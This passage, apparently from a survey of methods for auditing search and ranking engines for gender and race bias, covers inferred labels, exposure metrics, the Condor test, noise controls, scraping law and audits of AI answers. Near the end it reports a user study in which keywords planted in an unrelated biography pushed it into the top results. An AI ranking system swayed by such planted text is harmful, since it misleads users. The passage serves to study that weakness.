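Step 3 is the biggest obstacle for an outsider, who can't run LinkedIn's engine on a separate set of people. The closest substitute is to find people in the audited results whose gender or race is known and measure the errors on them. LinkedIn could use the full method, although members who disclose their race may not be typical of the rest.

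### Should auditors guess at all?

People may leave their race off a profile on purpose, and an auditor who guesses it overrides that choice. Guessing also forces people into the auditor's categories. Ghosh and colleagues call their own gender and race categories problematic, since they had to use the ones the software offered. Osoba and colleagues warn that others could use a stored list of names and guessed races to identify people or to discriminate, and that these harms fall hardest on the people the measurement is supposed to protect.

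They reply that nobody can detect racial bias without some information about race. This problem has existed in US lending for years. The law forbids lenders to discriminate by race but, outside mortgages, generally bars them from recording it. Xin and colleagues recount that regulators used inferred race in a series of car-loan cases that began with Ally Bank in 2013. Critics questioned whether guesses could justify such serious penalties.

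The reply justifies estimating group totals but not keeping a label next to anyone's name, because an auditor needs the labels only long enough to count them. LinkedIn's system for measuring racial fairness takes this approach. One team holds BISG probabilities and another holds the rankings and outcomes. They combine the two under encryption, decrypt only the group averages and delete the individual data. Members can also opt out, according to *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (2024). The system still weights people by their probabilities, so it can understate gaps, as averaging does. Osoba and colleagues acknowledge that BISG errors can carry through to the results, and they leave better calibration to future work.

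An outside auditor can't set up an encrypted exchange without the company, but can delete names after labelling and publish only totals. This reduces the risk of misuse but doesn't help people whom the categories leave out. For non-binary people, even a statistical correction would probably fail, because their first names may differ too little from other people's for a classifier to tell them apart. The error rates would add up to nearly 1, so the correction would again divide by almost zero.

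Asking people which group they belong to is the only way to count them properly, and it answers the objection about consent. Ghosh and colleagues add that if people are reluctant to answer, or someone could misuse the data, designers should consider whether to rank people by algorithm at all. But voluntary answers have their own bias. LinkedIn tried to correct for self-selection among the 6% who answered, and got the direction of the bias right but not its size.

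An outside auditor could guess the group of everyone on the list and ask a random sample of them which group they belong to. If 200 people of one gender replied and the guesses were wrong for a tenth of them, the margin of error on that error rate would be about four percentage points. That is precise enough for a useful correction for wrong guesses, as long as the people who reply are not unusually easy or hard to label.

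## Testing whether a ranking depends on gender or race once qualifications are counted

Even with perfect gender labels, a test of statistical parity can't distinguish bias from a real difference in qualifications, so an engine that ranks purely by experience can fail it. An engine that discriminates can also pass. Suppose women and men alternate down the page, but every woman has five more years of experience than the man just above her. The shares are even, so the engine passes despite ranking women lower than their experience warrants. Ferrara (2026) criticises parity metrics on both grounds in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*.

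### Exposure in proportion to merit

An auditor could instead compare each group's exposure with its merit. *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings* (Singh and Joachims, 2018) gives an example with six applicants for a software job. The three men have relevance scores of 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, and the three women have 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75. A score of 0.77 means 77% of employers who run the search would find the applicant relevant.

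Sorting by relevance puts all three men first. Under the logarithmic attention model, the men then average 71% of the exposure that first place gets, and the women average 39%. A gap of 0.03 in relevance has left women with 45% less exposure. (The paper says 30% less, which is roughly the difference in percentage points.)

Merit-based exposure requires each group's average exposure to be proportional to its average relevance. Singh and Joachims measure departures from this with the disparate treatment ratio:

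$$\text{DTR} = \frac{E_M / U_M}{E_W / U_W}$$

Here $E$ and $U$ are the average exposure and average relevance of each group, men and women. A fair ranking scores 1, and this one scores about 1.75 in the men's favour. No single order of these six people scores 1. The closest puts one man first, then the three women, then the other two men, and scores 1.07. Singh and Joachims therefore have the engine switch between several orders, so that each group's exposure is proportional to its relevance on average.

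In this example, equal exposure would work almost as well as merit-based exposure, because the groups are nearly equal in relevance. It would lower search quality by only 0.4%. But if the women's relevance scores were 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, equal exposure would still give them about half the top positions, while merit-based exposure would give them very few.

*Fair Ranking as Fair Division* (2022) shows that proportional exposure can still produce envy, where a candidate would do better with another candidate's positions, and can distribute clicks and other benefits unfairly.

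The bigger problem for an outside auditor is that relevance scores are missing, so the auditor can't tell from the list alone whether it is fair by this standard. In the list M M F M M F M F F F, men get 1.58 times as much exposure as women under the logarithmic model. That is fair if the men's average relevance is also 1.58 times the women's (for example, 0.79 and 0.50), but unfair if the groups are equally relevant.

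The company's own relevance scores would not necessarily show whether the ranking is fair. Singh and Joachims assume that true relevance is known, but engines often estimate it from clicks. *The Impact of Group Membership Bias on the Quality and Fairness* (Vardasbi, de Rijke and colleagues, 2023) studies what happens when users click less on one group than on equally relevant members of another. Suppose women and men both have a true relevance of 0.75, but recruiters click on women only 80% as often. The engine then estimates women's relevance at 0.60, and a ranking that gives men 25% more exposure gets a perfect fairness score.

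Vardasbi and colleagues can correct for this bias, but only by assuming that relevance has the same distribution in both groups over a set of searches. An auditor who wants to know whether the groups differ in merit can't make that assumption.

### The idea behind Condor

*Auditing for Demographic Bias in Opaque Rankings* (Ferrara, Abrate and colleagues, 2026) presents Condor, a method that needs no relevance scores. It tests whether rank is still associated with gender or race after accounting for the qualifications an auditor can see. The regressions and matching in the resume audit had the same purpose, but Condor doesn't assume that each qualification has a linear effect.

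Suppose the first five people in the ten-result list M M F M M F M F F F hold a certificate relevant to the job and the last five don't. Women rank 3.4 places lower than men on average. Among certificate holders, the one woman is at rank 3, the same as the men's average. Among the others, the women average 1.25 places below the one man. The average of these two gaps is about 0.6 of a place, so the certificate accounts for most of the original difference.

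To see whether the remaining gap could be luck, an auditor can shuffle the genders within each half of the list. There are 25 possible arrangements with one woman among the certificate holders and one man among the others. Twenty of them produce a gap at least this large in either direction, so the list provides no evidence that gender matters beyond the certificate.

Real candidates have many qualifications and few exact matches, so Condor compares degrees of similarity:

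1. For every pair of people, measure how similar they are in qualifications, in protected attributes and in rank. This gives three square tables.
2. Use the qualifications to predict the other two tables, and subtract the predictions.
3. Check whether the similarities left over in the protected attributes go with those left over in rank. The result is the Protected Attribution Score (PAS), from 0 to 1.
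4. Redraw everyone's protected attributes at random, with odds based on their qualifications, and recompute the score. In the example, each certificate holder would have a 20% chance of being a woman and everyone else an 80% chance. After 1,000 redraws, the p-value is the proportion of scores at least as high as the real one.

### The formulas

Call the three tables $K_X$ (qualifications), $K_Z$ (protected attributes) and $K_R$ (rank). For numerical features, the similarity between two people with values $u$ and $v$ is

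$$k(u,v) = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert u-v\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Two identical people score 1, two very different people score close to 0, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the score falls as their differences grow. For categorical attributes such as race, a similar formula counts the attributes on which two people differ.

Step 2 uses a matrix that removes what the qualifications explain:

$$M = I - K_X(K_X + n\varepsilon I)^{-1}, \qquad \tilde K_Z = M K_Z M, \qquad \tilde K_R = M K_R M$$

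Here $n$ is the number of people, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant (0.001 by default) that keeps the calculation stable.

Step 3 turns the remaining similarities into distances and centres them so that every row and column averages zero:

$$\tilde D_{ij} = \tilde K_{ii} + \tilde K_{jj} - 2\tilde K_{ij}, \qquad \bar D = H\tilde D H, \qquad H = I - \tfrac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^{\top}$$

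The score is the correlation between the two centred tables, known as a distance correlation:

$$\text{PAS} = \frac{\langle \bar D_R, \bar D_Z\rangle}{\sqrt{\langle \bar D_R, \bar D_R\rangle\,\langle \bar D_Z, \bar D_Z\rangle}}$$

The angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. If $B$ redraws give scores $s_1$ to $s_B$ and the real score is $s$, then

$$p = \frac{\text{number of redraws with } s_b \ge s}{B}$$

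The conversion to distances makes no difference. Centring cancels the terms $\tilde K_{ii}$ and $\tilde K_{jj}$, because each depends on only one person in the pair, and leaves $-2H\tilde K H$. The factor of −2 then cancels in the correlation, leaving the normalised score of an older test, kernel conditional independence (KCI), as Ferrara and colleagues define it. If both tests use the same similarity formulas, they give the same score. Condor's innovation over KCI is therefore how it obtains a p-value.

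PAS has no sign, so it doesn't show which group is worse off. An auditor who gets a significant result still needs something like a regression to find which group that is and how many places it loses. Ferrara and colleagues also warn against comparing scores from different datasets.

### Direct or indirect influence

Ferrara and colleagues pair Condor with a second test, which checks for an association between rank and protected attributes without accounting for qualifications. Together the two tests give four possible readings:

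| Associated overall? | Associated after qualifications? | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | No influence |
| Yes | No | Indirect influence, through qualifications |
| Yes | Yes | Direct influence |
| No | Yes | "Causally impossible" |

These readings depend on three assumptions. The first is that qualifications affect rank and that the engine uses only these qualifications and perhaps the protected attributes. The second is that rank doesn't affect qualifications. This is reasonable for one search but less so over years, because a high rank leads to jobs that then appear on a resume. The third is that nothing else in the analysis causes a person's gender or race.

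The proof also relies on an unlisted assumption, that different influences never cancel out. In the alternating list at the start of this section, women's extra experience raises their rank and the engine's bias lowers it by about as much. Gender and rank then look unrelated overall but are strongly related among people with equal experience. This combination is listed as impossible in the table, yet it is the hidden discrimination that parity metrics miss. Exact cancellation is unlikely, but with limited data an auditor can't distinguish it from near-cancellation, and so should investigate this result as possible discrimination.

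### How well did it work?

Ferrara and colleagues compared Condor with KCI and two other tests. One, partial distance correlation, directly removes the effect of qualifications from distances. The other, conditional mutual information, measures how much information the protected attributes give about rank once the qualifications are known.

They first generated lists of 1,000 artificial people and set the weight β that the ranking gave to protected attributes. At β = 0 the ranking used only qualifications, and at β = 1 only protected attributes. They then used real records of 6,172 criminal defendants and 48,842 people in an income dataset, but built the rankings themselves to control β. They also checked the test by replacing the protected attribute with random noise, which a good test should ignore.

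| Test | Artificial people | Real records | Random attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condor | Detected influence, no false alarms at β = 0 | Detected more as β rose | No false alarms |
| KCI | Some false alarms | Similar to Condor | False alarms |
| Partial distance correlation | False alarms in most settings | Similar to Condor | False alarms |
| Conditional mutual information | Similar to Condor | Did not follow β | Not discussed |

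The random-attribute check is the best evidence for Condor, because a test that detects discrimination on a randomly assigned attribute is useless to an auditor. KCI probably fails this check because of its p-values or settings, since it uses the same underlying score as Condor.

The recidivism results are less convincing than the paper suggests. Every method reported no influence for β below 0.5, and Ferrara and colleagues call this correct. But they had built direct influence into the ranking whenever β was above zero, so the tests missed it. This may be because scores predicted from protected attributes alone vary less from person to person than scores predicted from nine other features, which would make a weight of 0.4 a weaker influence than it sounds.

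As β increased, the test results for the defendants changed from no influence to indirect influence and then to direct influence. The relationship between the defendants' protected attributes and their other features stayed the same, so the change reflects how easily the tests could detect the bias. "No influence" in the table therefore means that the tests detected no influence, and "indirect influence" may include direct influence too weak to detect.

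The paper is also inconsistent about qualifications that fully reveal the protected attribute. It states that a correct test should find nothing in this setting, but reports that Condor detected direct influence in every such setting, and it defines the setting in two opposite ways. In principle, no test of this kind can work there, because there are no comparable men and women. This would happen, for example, if one listed qualification were membership of a women's engineering society with no male members, and every woman on the list belonged to it.

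In a final experiment, Ferrara and colleagues treated the outcomes recorded in five datasets as rankings. Most protected attributes showed no influence, but race showed direct influence in the income dataset. No one knows the right answers for these datasets, and none of the rankings came from a search engine. The race result means high incomes were associated with race among people with similar recorded features, which is a finding about the economy, not an algorithm.

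### Qualifications the auditor can't see

On a live site, the first causal assumption is the hardest to meet. For instance, if women reply to recruiters less often and the auditor can't see LinkedIn's estimates of who will respond, Condor may report direct influence where there is none. Similarly, in the ten-result list, an auditor who didn't know about the certificate would test the full gap of 3.4 places.

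Roth, Saint-Jacques and Yu (2021), in *An Outcome Test of Discrimination for Ranked Lists*, note that outside auditors will almost never have all the features an algorithm uses. Their test instead uses outcomes, such as whether a candidate attracted a recruiter's attention. If an engine sorts people by expected outcome and ignores gender, people at each rank should on average do at least as well as those one rank below, regardless of the gender of either.

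One study applied this test to InstaJobs, a LinkedIn system that notified members about jobs. Using the system's scores for about 193,000 jobs, it ranked up to 11 candidates for each job and compared the outcomes of adjacent candidates. Women ranked directly above men had worse outcomes than those men in all ten comparisons, and eight of the differences were statistically significant. Men ranked directly above women had better outcomes than those women, as higher-ranked candidates should. The system therefore underrated men, and a direct check of its scores confirmed this.

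The outcome test can miss a small bias because the higher-ranked person is usually somewhat better anyway. Any prejudice in the outcomes also distorts the test, such as recruiters paying less attention to equally good women. An outsider who can't see the engine's features usually can't see what happened to the candidates either.

### False alarms and computing time

Condor's p-value could be misleading even if the auditor has every relevant feature. The method is exact only if the auditor knows the true probability of each gender or race for every combination of qualifications. In practice, the auditor has to estimate these probabilities, often from guessed labels. *Sequential Conditional Independence Testing with Machine Learning Models* (2026) finds that the usual worst-case limit on the extra false alarms from estimation errors is much too pessimistic, but some risk remains.

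The problem affects the whole family of tests. *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof that no test can limit false alarms for every possible kind of data and still have useful power. It traces many of KCI's false alarms to errors in estimating what the control variables explain. *Practical Kernel Tests of Conditional Independence* (2024) also finds that bias in this step raises the false-alarm rate in limited samples. Condor's redraws go through the same step as the real data, which should help, but only if the estimated odds are accurate.

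Computing time is a smaller obstacle. It grows with the cube of the number of people, so doubling the list multiplies the time by about eight. Testing a search with 1,000 results and 1,000 redraws takes roughly a trillion basic operations, and an ordinary computer can finish those in minutes. The income dataset is much harder because each table would have about 2.4 billion entries. Ferrara and colleagues suggest standard approximations for lists of that size.

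### Which qualifications should count?

Condor treats every feature on the auditor's list of qualifications as a legitimate reason for a higher rank, so the choice of features partly determines the result. For example, an engine that ranks mothers lower for career breaks can pass the test if the list includes unbroken employment, but fail if it doesn't.

Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018), in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, use the term "omitted-variable bias" for the problem of unseen qualifications. The opposite mistake, included-variable bias, is to control for an irrelevant factor, which can hide discrimination. Adding controls reduces the first problem but can worsen the second, so an auditor can't avoid bias simply by controlling for everything on a resume.

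Their solution, risk-adjusted regression, has three steps. The auditor first uses all the available features to estimate how well each possible decision would serve its purpose, for example how well a candidate would do the job. The auditor then compares groups after controlling only for that estimate, so a career break would count only as far as it predicted performance. Finally, the auditor calculates how much an unmeasured factor could change the result.

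This test works when the decision has a clear, measurable goal. Performance is hard to measure in many jobs, and an outside auditor rarely has data on it. The measure can also be biased, for instance if managers rate women lower than men for the same work. Criminal records can be biased too. If police arrest Black people more often than white people for the same conduct, a test that controls for prior arrests will count a ranking that repeats the disparity as fair.

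More data can't fully settle which qualifications are legitimate because, as Zehlike and colleagues point out, ideas of merit depend on a person's worldview and understanding of equal opportunity. For example, someone who thinks a contest is fair if it rewards present skill will accept a degree from an expensive university as a qualification, but someone who thinks the contest should also allow for unequal chances to acquire that skill may not.

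An auditor can show how the result depends on which features count as qualifications by running the test twice. The first run controls only for features that nearly everyone accepts, such as a licence the job requires by law. The second adds disputed ones, such as unbroken employment or previous job titles. If ranking is associated with gender or race in both runs, the association is harder to attribute to qualifications, although an unseen one could still be responsible. If the association disappears in the second run, the engine's defenders would need to justify using the disputed features.

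## General web search: noisy results, restricted access and AI answers

The tests of qualifications need a list of people with comparable features, but a general search engine such as Google mostly returns web pages. An auditor therefore first has to decide whose visibility each page affects. One way is to search for people by name and count each page about a person towards that person's group, as Urchs and colleagues did with German professors.

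### Searching for professors by name

Researchers searched Google for 1,382 professors by name and institution and collected the first 100 results for each. They sorted the results into six types, such as university pages, research profiles and news, then compared how many links of each type women and men had and how high those links ranked.

Men had more links in most categories, and more women than men had very few links. The differences in rank were small, and the paper reports them inconsistently. According to the findings section, men's research profiles and social media pages ranked higher, but according to the discussion section, women's did.

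Urchs and colleagues judged these results by their principle that search results should mirror real proportions. Applying it to link counts requires knowing how many links each professor ought to have, and the study has no such figure. In a smaller sample, men also reported more publications, so men's extra links may reflect a real difference in output. These data therefore can't establish the study's conclusion that current systems fall short of its standard.

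The sample is a bigger problem. The project was mainly about women at universities of applied sciences, which focus more on practice than on research. It therefore included all the women in the relevant departments there, but only random samples of everyone else.

| Professors | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science, applied sciences | 219 | 50 |
| Social work, applied sciences | 863 | 50 |
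| Computer science, traditional university | 50 | 50 |
| Social pedagogy, traditional university | 50 | 50 |
| Total | 1,182 | 200 |

About 92% of the women worked at universities of applied sciences, compared with half the men. If every professor at a traditional university had 60 links and every professor at a university of applied sciences had 40, whatever their gender, the men would average 50 links and the women about 42. The paper reports its Google results only by gender, so it can't rule out this explanation. Comparing women and men within each row of the table would fix the problem.

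The second part of the audit covers academic databases. Urchs and colleagues took 40 female and 40 male professors from the sample and collected the keywords on their university profiles. They searched for each keyword in the ACM Digital Library, Springer Link and Beltz, kept the top 1,000 results, and looked for the professors' names among the authors.

The searches returned 48,541 publications, but only 44 matched a professor in the sample. If women and men were equally easy to find, a split at least as uneven as 28 to 16 would still occur by chance about one time in ten. Urchs and colleagues rightly call this part exploratory. Most of the professors' work was missing for reasons unrelated to gender, such as being published in journals that these databases don't cover.

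### Why identical searches return different results

The paper does not mention repeated searches or a fixed location, so some of the small differences in rank could be noise. Even a small change in rank can alter a fairness score. If one search returns the ten-result list M M F M M F M F F F and a second search swaps the people at ranks 5 and 6, rND with a cut-off every five ranks falls from 0.60 to 0.20.

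*Scaling up Search Engine Audits* (Ulloa, Makhortykh and Urman, 2021) distinguishes two sources of variation in search results. Personalisation adjusts results to the user, for example by location or browsing history. Randomisation is the variation that remains when all conditions are the same. Some randomisation may come from live experiments, in which an engine shows a new ranking to randomly chosen users, as LinkedIn did with half its recruiters in 2018.

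| Source of variation | Control |
|---|---|
| Location | Run the machines being compared in the same region |
| Time | Start all the searches at the same moment |
| Browsing history and cookies | Clear the browser before every query |
| Browser | Use the same browser, or equal numbers of each |
| Live experiments and other randomness | Use several identical machines and repeat the collection |

Ulloa and colleagues cite a study by Hannak and others that varied users' age, gender, browsing history and location. Only history and location significantly affected Google's results. Later work found that results differ more as the distance between users grows.

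To apply these controls, Ulloa and colleagues built a browser extension that searches much as a person would. It types the query, scrolls down, clicks through to later pages and tries to collect 50 results. A new search starts every seven minutes, exactly on the minute. They ran 15 collections between February 2020 and May 2021, each using 20 to 720 automated browsers, and repeated several of them days to months later to see whether the results were stable.

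An auditor can estimate the noise by comparing identical searches. Suppose several machines in Berlin and several in Munich run the same query at the same moment, and the auditor records women's share of each top 20. Let $D_{\text{same}}$ be the typical difference between two machines in the same city, and $D_{\text{different}}$ the typical difference between machines in different cities. (Here "typical" means the square root of the average squared difference.) If the noise is independent and equally large in both cities, then

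$$\text{gap between cities} = \sqrt{D_{\text{different}}^2 - D_{\text{same}}^2}$$

When results typically differ by 4 percentage points between machines in the same city and by 5 between machines in different cities, the real gap between the cities is 3 points. An auditor with only one machine in each city could easily report a gap of 5 points, or none.

Using more machines averages out independent noise, but not a change that affects every machine that day, so auditors also need to repeat the whole collection. Auditors can also lose data when a search engine blocks automated browsers. In October 2020, Google's text results reached 99% of the automated Firefox browsers but only 30% of the Chrome ones, because Google detected automation more often in Chrome. If the blocked machines are mostly in one city or use one browser, an auditor may mistake the effect of blocking for a difference in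 results.

These controls also make the audit less realistic. A freshly cleared browser represents someone with no search history, and few real users are like that. Recruiting volunteers who share their own results solves this problem, but the auditor then loses control over when and where the searches are run.

### Which searches should an auditor run?

Searching by name shows what people find when they already know who they are looking for. Urchs and colleagues note that a science journalist usually searches for a topic first and looks up names later. A professor who never appears in searches for her topic gains little from many links under her name.

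A short list of queries also covers very little of what people search for. In a sample of Bing's records from two weeks in 2016, 16 million distinct queries produced 32 million views of results pages, an average of two per query. An auditor who tests fifty popular queries learns almost nothing about the rare ones, where results may be worse.

A better method is to define a set of real queries and draw from it at random. In *The Popular Get More Popular*, an audit of AI search engines, Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026) drew shopping queries at random across levels of search volume, with at most two per sub-topic. This limits how much the researchers' expectations affect the choice of queries.

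The auditor still has to decide how much weight to give each query. Suppose one query gets 900 searches a month and 20% of its results show women, while another gets 100 searches and 40% of its results show women. The average is 30% if the queries count equally, but 22% if they are weighted by number of searches. The unweighted average is better for judging how the engine handles different topics, and the weighted one for judging what users see.

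### Does the engine serve all its users equally well?

An engine can also be unfair to the people who search, for example by answering younger people's questions better than older people's. *Auditing Search Engines for Differential Satisfaction Across Demographics* (Mehrotra, Sharma and colleagues, 2017) tested Bing for this using Microsoft's own records of 4 million US users, who had given their age and gender when they registered. The researchers dropped anyone whose searches suggested a different age or gender, which probably also removed some honest users with unusual interests.

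They measured satisfaction in four ways: a score from a model of search success and effort, how often users reworded a query, how many results they clicked, and how many clicks led to a visit of more than 30 seconds. On all four measures, older users seemed more satisfied than younger ones. Satisfaction did not visibly differ between women and men.

The age gap could be misleading. If older people read more slowly, they will stay longer on a page whether or not it helps them. Older users also made more navigational queries, which look for a particular website and are easier to answer. Mehrotra and colleagues used three methods to separate satisfaction from such differences:

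1. Match the searches. They kept only navigational queries where users from every group saw the same top results and ended on the same page. This left 1.2 million page views, and most of the age gap disappeared.
2. Model the difficulty of the query. This method covers all kinds of queries but doesn't control for what the user wanted.
3. Compare pairs. For the same query, they took two users from different groups and judged which was more satisfied, but only when their behaviour differed by a wide margin. They then estimated how often each group came out ahead.

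The second method predicts a satisfaction measure $Y$ from the difficulty $X$ of the query:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y] = f^{-1}(\alpha_{agt} + \beta_{agt} X)$$

Here $f$ is a function suited to the measure's scale. The intercept $\alpha$ and slope $\beta$ differ for each combination of age group $a$, gender $g$ and topic $t$. At the same difficulty and topic, older users were still slightly ahead, especially in successful clicks on hard queries. They were also slightly ahead with the third method, but their chance of being the more satisfied of a pair was close to 50%. Gender made little difference with any method.

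The matching method is the most carefully controlled, but it keeps only successful searches, so it could not reveal whether Bing often failed younger users completely. The other two methods don't have this weakness, and they also showed only small gaps.

Mehrotra and colleagues then applied the third method to a competing search engine, using a week of data from a consumer panel. Older users again came out slightly ahead. Because two separately built engines showed the same pattern, the researchers suspect it reflects differences in how people search more than differences in service.

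Auditors can't tell from output rankings alone whether a search engine serves different groups of users equally well. The same ten links may satisfy one group but not another, and detecting this would require records of who searched and what they did next.

### What auditors may collect

Google's terms of service, as revised in May 2024, forbid automated access that violates a site's instructions to crawlers, and Google's own instructions bar crawlers from most of its results pages. An auditor who collects results automatically is therefore likely to break the terms, though doing so is not necessarily illegal.

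Christo Wilson, who co-wrote the resume audit, was among the researchers who sued the US government over the federal computer-crime law. They wanted to test hiring sites for discrimination by posting fake profiles and job openings, and feared prosecution. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal court in Washington held that violating a public website's terms does not by itself break that law. Other courts don't have to follow the ruling, and a company can still close an auditor's account or sue for breach of contract. In 2022, LinkedIn won a contract claim against the data company hiQ over scraping.

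Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers some rights to data from the largest platforms and search engines, including Google Search, Bing and LinkedIn. Researchers studying systemic risks in the EU, which include threats to the right to non-discrimination, can receive a company's internal data if a national regulator approves them. The detailed rules took effect on October 29, 2025. Under a separate provision, researchers who meet fewer conditions can get data that is already public on the site.

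Internal data could include the click records and relevance scores that outside audits lack. But a company can ask the regulator to change a request that would endanger security or trade secrets, and it would likely raise that objection if asked for its ranking formula.

Google has also tried to use copyright law against automated collection. In January 2025 it launched SearchGuard, which sends unfamiliar browsers a small test program to run and blocks those that fail. SerpApi, a company that sells Google results as data, found ways around it. Google sued SerpApi in December 2025 under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which bans bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works.

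A federal judge dismissed the suit on July 20, 2026, according to PPC Land's *Google loses DMCA bid to treat search scraping like DVD piracy*. She held that the Act does not protect results pages without copyrighted content and dismissed that part of the case permanently. She also dismissed the claim over pages with copyrighted material, such as licensed images, because Google had not shown that the images' owners authorised SearchGuard to protect them, but she let Google try again.

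*Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that Google's second attempt also failed. In November the judge gave Google until November 30 to amend its complaint again. Her decisions reduce one legal risk for auditors who collect ordinary results, but she did not rule that scraping is lawful or require Google to give anyone access.

Technical limits are a more immediate obstacle. LinkedIn hides names and caps the number of profiles an account can view. In September 2025, Google cut the maximum number of results per request from 100 to ten, so repeating the audit of professors would now take about 13,800 requests instead of 1,400. The ranking can also change while the auditor collects ten pages of results, so some links may appear twice and others not at all.

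*Why Google ranking data collection is changing* (Beus, 2026), an account from the search-data company SISTRIX, reports that many result lists now end before rank 100. The limit may be temporary, because Schwartz reported on October 30, 2026, in *Google Search Bringing Back 100 Search Results Parameter?* that Google might be restoring pages of 100 results.

### When the engine recognises the auditor

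A search engine can also send a suspected bot a page that looks normal but contains different results. Companies that track websites' positions on Google say this has happened to them since September 2026.

One of them, Nozzle, collected 27.5 million results pages between September 13 and October 9 and had enough earlier data to check 17.8 million of them. *Google feeds rank trackers swapped results on 8% of pages, Nozzle finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Nozzle found swapped results on 8.0% of pages, compared with 0.17% before. The pages showed no sign of the change, which Nozzle detected by comparing each page with earlier results for the same query. The websites it was tracking disappeared from the top ten on 58.6% of the swapped pages.

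A second company, DemandSphere, finds wrong results on about 11% of the pages it collects each day, as Rijo reports in *Google returns wrong results on 11% of DemandSphere's daily rank checks*. SISTRIX has seen swapped results too. All three companies sell search data, and the figures come from their own systems, but their accounts agree. Google had made no public statement by October 19. Beus believes Google's main targets are AI companies that want to use its results, and that firms such as SISTRIX are also affected.

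None of this suggests that Google has tried to fool fairness auditors. But a search engine that can recognise automated searches could show auditors a more balanced list than it shows everyone else.

Some of the controls for noise would make it easier for a search engine to detect an audit and return misleading results. Twenty machines in a rented data centre, all with empty browsers and searching exactly on the minute, don't look like twenty ordinary people. If the engine treats all twenty the same way, comparing them with one another won't reveal the deception.

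Nozzle's method works when the earlier results were genuine and the change is large. It would probably miss an engine that moved two women up a few places on each page, because that looks like ordinary reshuffling. A stronger check is to have volunteers record their own results with a browser extension while the auditor's machines run the same queries. A persistent difference between the two sets of results would be a warning sign, although personalisation could also cause it.

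Repeated searches help against occasional swaps. If each search independently has an 8% chance of returning a swapped page, the chance that at least two out of three do is less than 2%. Nozzle found that the swapping usually stops within days, so searches a few minutes apart may not be independent. Auditors should spread the repeats over several weeks.

### Measuring groups in AI answers

Even a genuine list of results matters less when an AI-written answer replaces it or draws attention away from it. In Allawati and colleagues' eye-tracking study, AI-written answers above the list took much of the readers' attention.

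Metrics such as rND and AWRF need a ranking, so they can't score the text of an AI answer, which has no fixed ranks. The answer might name several people in one sentence, in an order that suits the explanation, and name different people when someone asks the same question again. Often the only ordered output is the list of sources, and a source may be about someone the answer doesn't name.

Monaco and colleagues replaced rank with two simple rates. For brand $k$,

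$$\text{mention rate}_k = \frac{\text{answers that name } k}{\text{all answers}}, \qquad \text{citation rate}_k = \frac{\text{answers that cite } k\text{'s website}}{\text{all answers}}$$

Researchers asked three AI systems, from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity, 80 shopping questions in Italian. They asked each question with and without a description of the buyer, with web search on and off, and ten times in each setting, collecting 19,200 answers. The most popular fifth of brands got 1.4 to 2.8 times as many citations as the average brand, and web search did not remove this advantage.

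This audit covered companies, but the method would also work for people. An auditor could ask many times for leading economists in Germany, count the women named, and compare their share with a baseline. If an answer named only the first three people in the ranking M M F M M F M F F F, it would leave out four of the five women. On a results page, a user might still scroll down and see them.

Such an audit needs many questions as well as many repeats. With ten repeats of one question, the estimated mention rate for a person whose true rate is 50% has a standard error of 16 percentage points. More repeats reduce that error, but the estimate still applies to only one question. Monaco and colleagues therefore calculated their margins of error by resampling whole questions, each with all its answers.

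Citation rates can mislead when a system doesn't always search. With web search available, OpenAI's model used it in 98% of answers and Google's in 44%. The researchers also queried the systems through APIs. Ulloa and colleagues note that search engine APIs sometimes return different results from the public website, and the same may be true of AI systems.

A second experiment by Monaco and colleagues resembles the planted-resume method. They gave four language models five product pages to rank, then replaced the real brand on one page with an invented name. The page fell in the ranking, even though the product facts were the same. Rewriting the text in a more persuasive style, with the real name and the same facts, made almost no difference to the ranking.

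If the models also recommend people with familiar names more often, their answers will favour those who are already well known. In a field where most famous people are men, women would then get fewer mentions even if the model did not use gender. Monaco and colleagues did not test this, but they cite earlier studies in which language models used for decision support penalised names associated with women and racial minorities, which would be a more direct form of bias.

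### What ordinary users notice

For all these measures, the auditor must choose the groups in advance. Rezk and colleagues tried a more open approach called participatory auditing, in which users judge a system by their own standards. In late 2025 they held three workshops with 21 people, who used a purpose-built search engine for Wikipedia.

Participants searched for "famous doctor" with two ranking methods. The first matched keywords and scored an nDCG of only 0.09. The second used a language model to judge meaning and scored a perfect 1. Participants preferred the second list, but some noticed that the doctors all seemed to be dead men, mostly European. nDCG can't detect this because it measures only relevance. A fairness metric could have detected the imbalance in gender or geography, but only if auditors had included those categories, and few auditors would have thought to check whether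 the doctors were alive.

Before the participants used the search engine, the organisers had shown them a Wikipedia search for "chemist" whose results lacked gender and ethnic diversity. The participants may therefore have been looking for the same problem in the list of doctors.

They were worse at noticing a result that didn't belong. For the query "Tylenol", the researchers had added the words "relevant", "true" and "Tylenol" to the title and summary of an unrelated biography, which moved it from rank 17 into the top five. Participants accepted the list until the organisers repeatedly asked them to look more closely. Rezk and colleagues think the good results earlier in the session had made participants trust the system.

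Participants also tried a button that evened out representation in the results. One compared such fixes to "adding tape to fix a problem that occurred much earlier", an objection that also applies to re-ranking. Another raised the baseline problem, pointing out that nobody can tell whether 20 is a lot without knowing what the whole looks like.

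## How the metrics disagree on the same rankings

An auditor who has set a baseline and labelled everyone correctly still has to choose a metric, and that choice can change the audit's conclusion. The table compares the main metrics, and its last column gives their scores for the list M M F M M F M F F F against a baseline of one half, with a cut-off every five ranks for rND, rKL and rRD.

| Metric | What it compares | Baseline | Attention model | More than two groups? | Shows direction? | Needs relevance? | Ten-result list |
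|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of shares | Share of the top-k | Auditor's choice | None | One at a time | Yes | No | 0 at rank 10, −0.30 at rank 5 |
| rND | Shares at several cut-offs | Full list | Logarithmic | No | No | No | 0.60 |
| rKL | Shares at several cut-offs | Full list | Logarithmic | Yes | No | No | 0.28 |
| rRD | Ratios at several cut-offs | Full list | Logarithmic | No | Unreliably | No | 0.75 |
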